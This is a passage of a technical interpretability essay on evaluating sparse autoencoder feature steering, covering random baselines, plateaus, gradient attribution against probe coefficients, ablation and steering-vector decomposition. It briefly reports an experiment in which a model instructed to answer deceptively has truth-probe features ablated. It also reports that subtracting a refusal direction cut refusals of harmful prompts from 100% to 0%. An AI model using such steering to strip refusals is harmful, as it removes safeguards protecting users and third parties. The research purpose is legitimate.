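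When Lee and Heimersheim compared SAEs with L0 values of about 30, features from the basic end-to-end SAE had the weakest effects. This was surprising because that SAE is trained to preserve the model's output. They suggest that its feature directions are closer to isotropic, which would weaken their effects for the same reason that isotropic random directions have weak effects. They also note that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

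The same reasoning may explain the effect of L0. An SAE limited to a few features per token has to account for most of the activation with those few, so their directions may lie closer to the ones along which activations vary most. The covariance-matched mixture controls for this only on average over many directions. A stricter control for an individual feature would be a random direction along which activations have the same variance as along the feature's direction, $d_i^{\top}\Sigma d_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $d_i$ has length 1.

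All these results are means over tokens, and a mean can hide a few contexts with very large effects. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at some individual curves, they found the advantage of mixtures over isotropic directions less clear.

### How a plateau can reverse a ranking

A plateau makes the comparison between two features depend on the length of the edit. In an invented example, the readout is the change in a late-layer activation. Steering feature A changes it by 0.02 per unit of length at every length. Steering feature B changes it by 0.002 per unit up to a length of 30, and by 0.05 per unit after that.

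| Length of the edit | Effect of A | Effect of B | A per unit of length | B per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 70 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

A is ten times as sensitive as B at an edit length of 10, but B has almost one and a half times the effect of A at 70. The curves cross at a length of 48, so a study using small edits and one using large edits would rank the features in opposite orders, even if both measured correctly.

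Reporting the length needed to reach a fixed effect doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking still depends on which effect is chosen. Feature A reaches an effect of 0.5 at a length of 25 and feature B at 38.8, but A reaches 1.5 at 75 and B at 58.8. Giglemiani and colleagues tried several ways of summarising such curves and chose the point where the effect rises fastest. That works for curves with a sharp jump, but feature A's curve is a straight line, so it has no steepest point. When curves cross, it's safer to publish them whole, together with the curve for a random baseline.

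Real curves have similar shapes. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs to greater lengths, the KL divergence stayed low at first and rose sharply from a length of about 50. An experiment run only at a length of 30 would miss this rise, and the errors would seem to have little effect. The curves for ordinary SAEs stayed close to the curve for the covariance-matched mixture.

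### Are feature directions special after all?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction while keeping their length fixed. They measured the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest angle at which the change in a late layer passes a threshold. They compared this angle for two separate directions with the angle for combinations of the two, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$.

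If the model responds in the same way to a pair of directions and to their mixtures, once the scale of each direction is taken into account, $p$ is 2. If it responds more readily to the individual directions, $p$ is larger. Suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle $\theta$. An equal mixture then breaks it at an angle $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ given by

$$\sin\theta_{\text{mix}}=2^{\frac12-\frac1p}\,\sin\theta.$$

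At $p=2$ the factor is 1, so mixing makes no difference. At $p=2.3$ it is 1.05, and it approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
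| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A contrastive direction is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of matched texts, such as sentences about "he" and the same sentences about "she". The random differences apply the same averaging to 30 randomly paired texts. They share the covariance of real activations and lack only a common concept, so they are a demanding control. Contrastive directions beat this control, and their $p$ was also above 2 in five other models.

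This is better evidence than the 2024 comparisons that models treat some directions specially, but the effect is small. With $p=2.28$, a mixture of two equally sensitive SAE directions needs only about 4% more movement, measured by the sine of the angle, than either direction alone. The effect may be small partly because the SAE directions are misaligned with the true features. In a toy model with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found $p$ between 3 and 3.4, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features.

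The exponent also doesn't measure steering sensitivity. The calculation divides sensitivity out, so a direction that needs a very large edit can have the same $p$ as one that needs a small edit. With KL divergence as the readout, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. The SAE result comes from the 33 most active features in one SAE, and typical features may behave differently. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by searching for high $p$ didn't otherwise behave like features.

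Isotropic baselines are still in use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how much a small movement along a direction changes the output logits. Compared with 16 isotropic directions, it found a change 90.4% larger for difference-of-means directions and 37.6% larger for directions from linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. A difference of means inherits the covariance of the activations, which alone could account for some of the 90.4%. A baseline of random differences like those in the 2026 plateau experiment would show how much.

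### What each control tests

Each kind of control rules out a different explanation for a feature's effect. Every edit in the table has the same length as the edit along the tested feature.

| Control | What it means if the tested feature has a larger effect |
|---|---|
| Isotropic direction | The length of the edit doesn't explain the whole effect |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Nor does the typical variance of activations |
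| Random live feature | The feature steers more strongly than a typical feature of the same SAE |
| Feature with a similar firing frequency | Differences in firing frequency don't explain the advantage |

Comparing a feature with random directions tests whether the SAE has found something the model responds to. Using an isotropic direction of the same length also controls for how a long edit weakens the rest of the residual stream through normalisation. But if almost every feature in a dictionary beats isotropic directions, as in GPT-2, the comparison gives no reason to choose one feature over another.

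Comparing a feature with random features from the same SAE tests the choice of feature. Random features share any properties that training gives to all of the SAE's decoder directions, so they are the right control for a selection method such as the output score. A feature that passes this test can still fail the others. If an SAE's features are generally weaker than covariance-matched mixtures, the best of ten features could be much stronger than the other nine and still weaker than a random mixture.

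The control features should be live, meaning that they fire on at least some texts. A feature that never fires may have received little training, and its decoder direction may be close to its random starting value. Including many dead features would weaken the control and make the tested feature look more impressive. The researcher must also decide whether to allow control features that are already active in the prompt. Lee and Heimersheim excluded these, so their results describe what happens when steering introduces a feature that was inactive in the prompt.

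Firing frequency matters because rare and common features may have different kinds of direction. A punctuation feature fires constantly and may affect grammar in most contexts, while a feature for a particular bridge rarely fires. If a selection method tends to pick common features, its advantage over random features could be due to frequency alone.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows how to match features on frequency, although it compares groups of features on an accuracy score, not on steering. It ranks the live features in each SAE by how often they fire, then pairs each tested feature with the nearest unused control within a set number of percentile points. A limit of 5 points matched 55.2% of the tested features and reduced the average difference in frequency from 0.715 standard deviations to 0.034. A limit of 20 points matched 86.2% but left a difference of 0.165. Close matching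 therefore discards many features, and the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. Matched features can also differ in kind, since a feature for commas and a feature for the word "the" may fire equally often.

Giglemiani and colleagues applied frequency matching to whole activations. They encoded a real activation from GPT-2 small and replaced each active feature with one drawn from the ten features closest to it in firing frequency, keeping the activation values. They then moved the original activation towards the result and recorded how far they had moved it when the late layers changed fastest.

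| Target of the movement | Mean length at the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, matched on frequency and on cosines between features | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, matched on frequency only | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 26.2 |

Matching frequencies closed about a quarter of the gap between random and real activations. Also matching the cosines between each feature and the most active one closed nearly 80% of it. So random features can be a poor control for related ones even when their frequencies match, because the relations between features affect the result. Some of the improvement from matching cosines comes from distance, since the targets matched only on frequency were further from the starting activations. Measuring movement relative to that distance narrowed the gap between the two kinds of synthetic activations. All four directions also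 subtract the original activation, so these lengths don't show how the model would respond to adding the features.

### When the control changes the behaviour

A control edit can itself change the model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the open model OLMo 3.1 32B while it wrote stories. They took their steering direction from a linear probe that predicts whether the next event in a story will change a relationship between characters. They steered both ways along it, and also along one random direction at right angles to it, with 100 stories for each condition. A language model labelled the events, and they measured the average share of social events per story.

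The random direction lowered this share by 6.58 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.81 points at strength 32, where one unit of strength is the standard deviation of activations along the probe direction. The table shows how the probe direction's effect, in percentage points, changes with the reference.

| Reference | Towards social events, 16 | Away from them, 16 | Towards, 32 | Away, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
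| No steering | +17.1 | −24.4 | +26.1 | −32.7 |
| Random direction | +23.7 | −17.8 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

The model seems easier to push away from social events than towards them when compared with no steering, but the opposite holds when compared with the random direction. At a strength of 8, steering towards social events produced an increase of 3.6 points over no steering, which could be due to chance, but 6.7 points over the random direction, which passed the paper's significance test.

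Half the difference between the results of steering in the two directions doesn't depend on the choice of reference, because any reference cancels. It is 20.7 points at a strength of 16 and 29.4 points at 32. It measures how well the direction controls the share of social events, but leaves out any change common to both directions.

The random direction may have reduced the share because any strong edit disrupts stories in a way that leaves fewer social events, or because this vector happens to point away from them. Jung and colleagues added the random vector with only one sign. Adding it with the opposite sign would help distinguish these explanations, since general disruption should lower the share again, while a chance alignment should raise it.

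More random directions would help too. One hundred stories give a fairly precise estimate of one random vector's effect, but no estimate of how much the effect varies between vectors. If the tested direction were no different from $n$ random ones, it would have the largest effect with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is 50% with one random direction and falls to 5% with 19. The same applies to random features.

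*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compared the 100 highest-ranked features with 32 partly random sets on Gemma 2 2B. Each set kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Each set therefore shared, on average, about 75 features with the top 100, so the spread of success rates across these sets probably understates how much fully random sets would differ.

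Some of these sets beat the original, but if all 33 were equally good, the original would have only a 1 in 33 chance of coming first. In one of the paper's tests, which involved conflicts between the model's knowledge and the prompt, the success rate of steering had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across five random seeds. With errors of that size, the best of 32 equally good sets would score about 4 points above their average by luck. The original set's position in the whole distribution is a fairer summary of such an experiment. If it is near the middle, the ranking has added little within the top 150 features, but a position near the top would support the ranking even if a few random sets scored higher.

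## Activation evidence, gradients and measured effects

Researchers usually choose features to steer by searching through activations. For example, a researcher collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, ranks features by how strongly their activations correlate with refusal, and steers the highest-ranked ones. The assumption is that if a feature fires when a behaviour occurs, adding it will produce more of that behaviour.

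This assumption can fail even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose every request about weapons activates both a topic feature and a refusal feature, and the later layers use only the refusal feature. Both features predict refusals equally well, but steering the topic feature does nothing. More data from these prompts wouldn't help distinguish the two, because they always activate together. Guo and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically and measure its size in four language models.

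### Turning a correlation into a prediction

A correlation doesn't predict how much the output will change under a particular edit. Guo and colleagues get such a prediction from a linear probe, which here is a straight line fitted to a readout $m$. The input to the probe is the score $s=d_i\cdot h$ at the last token of the prompt, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The slope of the line is the probe coefficient,

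$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,m)}{\mathrm{var}(s)}.$$

Suppose the score is 0 in two prompts and 4 in two others, and the log probability of the correct answer is −3 in the first pair and −1 in the other. The slope is 0.5, so adding the direction with a strength of 2 should raise the log probability by 1. For an edit $\Delta(h)$ that may vary between prompts, the probe-implied change is

$$\rho=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[d_i\cdot\Delta(h)],$$

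where the dot product uses only the part of the edit at the last token.

The attribution is the first-order estimate of the same edit's effect,

$$A=\mathbb{E}[g(h)\cdot\Delta(h)],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the readout. For additive steering, it is the steering strength times the average gradient along $d_i$, as in the section on weights. The probe coefficient and this average gradient have the same units, so we can compare them directly. The coefficient comes from differences between prompts, while the gradient describes what happens when a single prompt's activations change slightly. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature in the SAE at once.

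### What natural prompts leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs alone do not, in general, determine the attribution. For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and $x_2=1$ in every prompt. The output could be $x_1$, $x_1+5(x_2-1)$ or $x_1-5(x_2-1)$. All three formulas give the same outputs on these prompts, and therefore the same correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients. But adding 1 to $x_2$ changes the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on the formula. We can't determine the size or sign of this effect from the prompts because $x_2$ never varies in them.

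The same problem arises whenever the average edit is not a combination of differences between observed activations. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so the differences between their activations span at most ten directions, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. Unsurprisingly, for the median feature, more than 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside the span of these differences.

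A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, and this proof would no longer apply if activations varied in every direction. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust conclusions from a few similar prompts, but it doesn't show that activation data can never reveal a steering effect. The proof also treats the model as a black box, whereas a researcher who has the weights can compute the gradient, including in directions the prompts don't cover.

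### Three sources of the gap

Even with varied prompts, the probe-implied change can differ from the attribution. Guo and colleagues split the difference into three terms. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average edit, $\bar g$ the average gradient, and $t$ the average change that the edit makes to the probe's score. Let $v=\mathrm{cov}(h,s)/\mathrm{var}(s)$, which describes how the activations typically differ between prompts whose scores differ by 1. Here $h$ covers all the prompt's tokens after the first, because an edit may affect tokens that the probe does not use. Then

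$$\rho-A=\underbrace{t(\beta-v\cdot\bar g)}_{\text{curved response}}+\underbrace{(t\,v-\bar\Delta)\cdot\bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar\Delta)\cdot(g-\bar g)\big]}_{\text{covariance of edit and gradient}}.$$

The paper gives a small example for each term. The table's last column adds the exact average change in the output, calculated from each formula.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Exact change |
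|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(X,X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the cubic example, the response is curved, so the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1 while the curve has a gradient of 3 at both points. The difference between the fitted slope and the average gradient is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction. SAE features rarely fire, so a normal distribution describes their activations poorly.

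In the $(X,X)$ example, the two coordinates are always equal, and the output depends only on $x_2$. A probe on $x_1$ has a slope of 1 because $x_2$ rises whenever $x_1$ does, but steering changes only $x_1$, so the output stays the same. The probe's error is called omitted-variable bias, and the same error occurred with the weapons feature. It should be common in SAEs, which often split a concept across several features that fire together. Guo and colleagues' probe may be especially prone to it because it uses the projection onto the decoder direction, which overlaps with other features, instead of the feature's activation.

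The covariance term is zero for additive steering because the edit is the same in every prompt. It matters for ablation, which changes the activations most in prompts where the feature is most active. If the model is also most sensitive in those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient underestimates the size of the attribution. In the last row of the table, this product is −0.5, while the average of the per-prompt products is −1.

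That row also shows that the attribution can be further from the actual change than the probe. Ablation lowers the activation from 2 to 0, and the gradient falls from 1 to 0 along the way. The attribution uses only the starting gradient, so it predicts twice the actual change. The probe is exactly right here because its line passes through the start and end points. The gap between $\rho$ and $A$ therefore measures the probe's error only when the edit is small enough for the gradient to be accurate.

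### How large is the gap?

Guo and colleagues studied one SAE at one layer in each of four models. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, naming a word's last letter and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects on the log probability of the correct answer. They estimated each coefficient within the groups of prompts described above, because a probe fitted across all groups would mostly reflect differences between answers and prompt lengths.

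The features were selected with FDFI, a method that scores how much each feature's activation helps predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. For each pair of a selected feature and a task, the ratio is the size of the attribution divided by the size of the probe coefficient. The table also shows the median ratio expected if the two sizes were equal apart from noise in the estimated coefficient.

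| Model | Pairs | Median ratio | Median ratio from noise alone | Pairs with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 22.6% | 35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 2.8% | 6.7% | 110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 3.2% | 17.0% | 17 |

The observed ratios are lower than noise alone would produce, so the gap is real. But the figure of 2.8 to 4.6% makes the gap look larger than the evidence supports. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical coefficient is about 36 times the attribution, but noise alone would make the coefficient look about 15 times too large. Only 227 of the 756 pairs show an individually significant gap.

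Noise also complicates the comparison of signs. The attribution and the coefficient have opposite signs for 22 to 36% of pairs, but noise alone would produce even more disagreement. The 141 pairs where both estimates differ significantly from zero are better evidence. The signs are opposite in 27 of them, so a researcher who relied on the coefficient would steer about a fifth of these features in the wrong direction.

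Guo and colleagues then picked the ten features with the largest coefficients for each task and steered them slightly in both directions. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of length. The attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly and had the right sign for all 380 pairs. This agreement mainly confirms that they computed the gradients correctly, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough step. The steering changed the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02 to 0.09%.

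### Predicting the effect of ablation

Ablating a feature is a harder test because the edit can be large. Guo and colleagues ablated one feature at a time at every token after the first and compared the actual change with two predictions.

| Model | Gradient gives the right sign | Probe gives the right sign | Correlation of gradient prediction with actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
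| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The gradient predicts the direction of the change well in all four models, but it predicts the size much less accurately in the Gemma models.

The probe scores below chance because the paper counts predictions of zero as having the wrong sign. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when the feature is inactive there. A probe that predicted zero for 60% of ablations and a random sign for the rest would score 20%. The low scores therefore don't mean that reversing the probe's predictions would work.

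Probes that average over all the prompt's tokens avoid most of these zeros. Guo and colleagues tested two, one using decoder scores and the other feature activations. Both still tended to predict effects several times larger than the attribution. The predicted signs disagreed with the attribution's in 46 to 54% of cases in the Gemma models, which is close to chance, but in only about 16% in Llama.

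In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating FDFI's top-ranked feature barely changes this, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter as long. The gradient predicts both results closely. However, Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required attribution to do better on the task, so it doesn't show how often FDFI's ranking and the measured effects differ like this.

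The ablations also show why researchers should multiply each prompt's edit by its own gradient before averaging. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient leaves out the covariance between them, which was larger than the product of the averages for 17 to 52% of pairs, depending on the model. Including the covariance changed the sign of the estimate for 4 to 26% of pairs.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

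The main steering test used steps far smaller than those researchers use to control a model. In a later test, Guo and colleagues steered by multiples of each feature's maximum activation, converted to a vector length. The table shows the range across models for the features FDFI selected.

| Size of the edit | Pairs where the measured effect differs from the attribution by more than half | Share of tests where the most likely answer token changes |
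|---|---|---|
| 1 maximum activation | 4–24% | 5–22% |
| 5 maximum activations | 65–74% | 30–68% |

At a steering strength of one maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign for about 95% of pairs or more. At five, its size was badly wrong for most pairs in every model. It was somewhat more accurate for the features with the largest coefficients, where its size was badly wrong for 39 to 60% of pairs at five. Even there, the attribution was closer than the probe coefficient for at least 95% of pairs, but a prediction can be closer than the probe coefficient and still be too inaccurate for choosing a steering strength.

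"Maximum" here means the highest activation on the evaluation prompts, which cover eleven narrow tasks. If a feature reaches 10 on those prompts and 50 on some other text, five times the maximum in this test equals the feature's natural maximum. Someone who takes maximum activations from a large public database may therefore find different limits from those in the table. The Golden Gate Bridge clamp used a larger multiple than any in this test.

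The test may also make gradients look more accurate than they are, because it averages over steering in both directions. Suppose steering with strength $x$ changes a readout by $0.1x+0.05x^2$. The gradient at zero is 0.1, so it predicts changes of 0.2 at $x=2$ and −0.2 at $x=-2$. The actual changes are 0.4 and 0. The two-way measure is $(0.4-0)/4=0.1$, which matches the gradient even though both predictions are wrong. Researchers who plan to steer in one direction should test that direction separately.

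On an activation plateau, the gradient can be close to zero even if a larger edit would have a strong effect, so a search based on gradients would miss the feature. One remedy is to average gradients at several points along the edit, which takes a backward pass for each point. Using gradients to make a shortlist and then running the model at the intended strength takes less compute.

### Does attribution pick better features?

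Guo and colleagues also tested whether attribution helps to choose among features. For 28 combinations of model and task, they checked which ranking put the most responsive feature first, meaning the one with the largest measured effect per unit of length. Random choice would pick that feature about 3.3 times out of 28.

| Ranking | 1 standard deviation of the score | 1 maximum activation | 2 maximum activations | 5 maximum activations |
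|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Attribution is clearly the best guide up to a strength of two maximum activations, but at five it does little better than chance. At that strength, ranking by total effect instead of effect per unit of length gives 10 successes for attribution and 8 for the probe coefficient. Both do better on this measure partly because features with higher maximum activations receive larger edits. These comparisons use the same prompts for the attribution and the measured effects, so they may also overstate how well attribution works on new prompts.

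In a separate test on new prompts, Guo and colleagues took up to ten features per task from each method and ablated each set together. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage over FDFI could be due to chance, and in Gemma 2 2B FDFI's sets had the larger average effect.

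The test favours attribution because attribution looks for the group of features with the largest total effect in one direction, which is also what the test measures. The other methods rank features separately, so they may combine features with opposite effects. If five features each raise a readout by 0.2 and five each lower it by 0.2, ablating all ten may change nothing, even though each one has an effect. A fairer test would choose features individually for attribution too, or let the other methods match signs.

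Before seeing the outcomes, Guo and colleagues had planned to compare attributions with probe coefficients, steer features with large coefficients in small steps, and ablate single features. They designed the noise analysis, the larger steering steps, the rankings and the tests of feature sets afterwards. The evidence that attribution predicts the effects of small edits and the signs of ablation effects is therefore stronger than the evidence on where gradients stop working or how much attribution improves selection.

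### Features that a truth probe uses

Some researchers use a probe that detects a concept to find related features, instead of examining features one at a time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the SAE features closest to the direction of a probe that separates true statements from false ones control the model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked features once by the dot product of each decoder direction with the probe's direction, and once by how strongly the gap between the two answers' logits responded to the feature's activation.

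The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those the gradient ranked highest. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated 16 features at a time. Ablating features high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested larger sets on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. On these new statements, ablating the probe's features still changed many more answers than ablating random ones, but adding gradients helped less.

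Tiwari and colleagues chose their most successful set of 16 features by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and its activation, without using the model's gradients. Ablating this set changed 17.6% of answers. Including activation makes sense because ablating a barely active feature removes little, however sensitive the model is to its direction. Neither of the original rankings included it. Activation data can improve the choice of features for ablation, even though correlations with the output predict steering poorly in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

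Ablating the shared features didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. This result comes from one probe at one layer, but it shows why a high rate of changed answers is not enough to confirm a feature's label.

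### Braking in a driving model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports the weak correlation, discussed in the first section, between how features respond to edited images and how steering them affects braking. Its comparison avoids some of the confounding in natural data, because the edits change the camera image but not the car's route or past motion. However, adding a pedestrian to the image can activate many features at once, while steering changes only one. A feature might respond reliably to pedestrians while other features cause the braking, as in the $(X,X)$ example.

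The paper doesn't report the number of points in the correlation, so its uncertainty is hard to judge. A correlation of 0.172 would need about 130 independent points to pass the usual 5% significance test. The points are features that responded most strongly to each edit. Selecting extreme responses usually strengthens a correlation, so the true correlation across the whole dictionary may be even weaker.

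A larger comparison in the same paper is more favourable to activation evidence. For each of 270 features, the paper correlated activation with aspects of the planned route across unedited scenes, then compared these correlations with the effects of steering.

| Aspect of the planned route | Correlation with steering effects | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 0.69 | 0.35 | 60% |
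| Braking | 0.43 | 0.37 | 57% |
| Curvature | −0.29 | −0.03 | 40% |

Activation evidence helps predict which features affect sideways movement and braking, but it predicts the direction of the effect poorly. The high correlation for sideways movement probably depends on a few features with large effects, since the rank correlation is only half as large. For curvature, assuming the opposite sign would have been more accurate. The steering tests used the 64 scenes where each feature was most active, and only increased its activation, so they don't show what would happen in scenes where the feature is normally off. They also measured planned routes, without letting the steered model drive.

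### Features that tracked a personality number

In a 2026 experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model to respond to personality scores in its prompt, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. The activations of some SAE features correlated with these scores at up to about 0.9, but steering those features had little or no reliable effect on the personality of the model's responses.

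The researcher then built a steering vector from the difference between prompts with anxious and calm language. Adding this vector did change the responses. The 32 SAE features that contributed most to the vector included 11 that distinguished anxious from calm language and none of the number-tracking features. Some of this overlap is expected, because the vector and those 11 features both came from contrasts between high-neuroticism and low-neuroticism prompts.

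The features in this case clearly track an instruction without controlling the behaviour it describes. The case is weaker evidence that features which track a behaviour fail to control it, because the requested number barely affected the behaviour. Across 90 responses, the correlation between the requested neuroticism and the neuroticism of the text was −0.015. The features may have failed to steer the model's personality because the model had not learned to use the number.

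The separation didn't hold for every behaviour. When the researcher repeated the comparison for refusal, 13 of the top 32 features that detected harmful prompts were also among the top 32 in a direction that changed refusals. Adding that direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 90%, and subtracting it cut refusals of harmful ones from 100% to 0%.

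## Effects on other features

A refusal rate or a token's probability can show whether steering had its intended effect, but not what else it changed. SAE features can show more of these changes because a dictionary contains thousands of features. For example, a researcher who steers a wedding feature can check whether features for family or religion also respond. Researchers can use features to measure the effects of steering in three ways.

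| Readout | What the SAE encodes | What a feature's response can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the steering vector | The vector alone | Overlap between the vector and the encoder's weights, plus the encoder's biases |
| Reading a later layer | The steered model's activations | The added vector and the response of the layers in between |
| Re-reading the text | The unsteered model's activations as it reads what the steered model wrote | The content of the steered text |

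### Encoding the steering vector itself

A decoder direction belongs to a known feature, so there is little reason to decompose it. Researchers use the autoencoder to encode steering vectors from other sources, such as the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts, to find out which features they contain.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this on a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For each of 290 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the activation at the non-corrigible answer from the activation at the corrigible one, and they averaged the differences to get the vector. They then passed this vector and a vector of zeros separately through an SAE for the same layer.

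| Feature | Activation for the steering vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector contains no features, so the right-hand column comes entirely from the SAE's learned offsets. The same two features came first for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested.

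The offsets are large because the SAE learned to encode ordinary activations, which share some components regardless of the text. An ordinary activation has a strongly negative dot product with the encoder direction of feature 4888, and a bias of about 86 cancels it, so the feature's score is usually near zero. Subtracting one prompt's activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds the bias.

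Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, but lengthening them is not enough to fix the problem. The corrigibility vector adds only about 6 to feature 4888's score. If it were ten times as long, it would add about 60, and the feature's activation would rise to about 149, even further from its usual value.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the decomposition reflects only the encoder bias, but this conclusion slightly overstates their result. Feature 12695 is not among the zero vector's top five features, so its activation for the zero vector is at most 10.74, and the steering vector contributes at least half of its 22.64 activation. Subtracting the zero vector's scores before applying the threshold would remove the bias and leave the dot product $w_j\cdot v$ for each feature $j$, where $v$ is the steering vector.

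SAEs also can't assign negative activations to features. A vector made by subtracting one activation from another should contain a negative amount of any feature that was more active in the one subtracted. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible answers. The SAE gives these features an activation of 0, as if they were irrelevant to the vector.

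Negative components can also make unrelated features appear. Feature 14004 fires strongly on non-corrigible answers, so the steering vector points away from it. The directions of features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine of −0.82, so pointing away from one means pointing towards the other. Feature 3517 therefore appears in the SAE's output, although it rarely fired on corrigible or non-corrigible answers. Keeping negative dot products would reveal the link to feature 14004 but would not remove feature 3517 from the list. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description may depend on the context, because the same vector could suppress feature 14004 where it is active and activate feature 3517 where feature 14004 is inactive.

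They propose encoding the two prompts separately and subtracting their feature activations, but leave testing this to future work. The SAE would then encode only ordinary activations, and the differences could be negative, but they would include reconstruction errors from both encodings. The same method works for a steered run by encoding the residual stream with and without the edit. At the edited layer, however, the result follows from the SAE's weights alone, so measuring how the model responds requires encoding a later layer.

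### How the added vector reaches later layers

As the section on feature weights explained, the residual stream carries the steering vector forward, so part of a later feature's response needs no computation in between. Let $r(h)$ be the sum of everything that the layers between the edit and the readout add to the residual stream $h$, and let $w'_j$ be the encoder direction of feature $j$ at the later layer. Steering changes that feature's score by

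$$\underbrace{\alpha\,w'_j\cdot d_i}_{\text{carried over}}+\underbrace{w'_j\cdot\big[r(h+\alpha d_i)-r(h)\big]}_{\text{computed in between}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=10$, $w'_j\cdot d_i=0.6$, and the layers in between lower the score by 2. The score then rises by $10\times0.6-2=4$. A researcher might conclude that the model uses feature $i$ to activate feature $j$, even though the layers in between reduced the increase.

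Carry-over is probably common, because SAEs trained on nearby layers often learn similar features. If layers 12 and 16 both have a wedding feature with nearly the same direction, steering the layer 12 feature will activate the layer 16 feature even if the model uses neither.

Researchers can subtract the carried part from a change in score, but not from a change in activation. Suppose feature $j$ has a score of −3 and a threshold of 1, and carry-over raises the score to 0. Its activation is 0 before and after, so subtracting 3 would give a response of −3 even though the activation did not change. In a TopK SAE, activations also depend on the scores of competing features. If an SAE rescales each input to a standard length, the edit also changes the scaling factor, so the subtraction is not exact even for scores.

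Another option is to edit one token and read the features at later, unedited tokens. The steering vector isn't added to their residual streams, so any change there must have come through attention. This avoids carry-over but misses whatever the model computes at the edited token.

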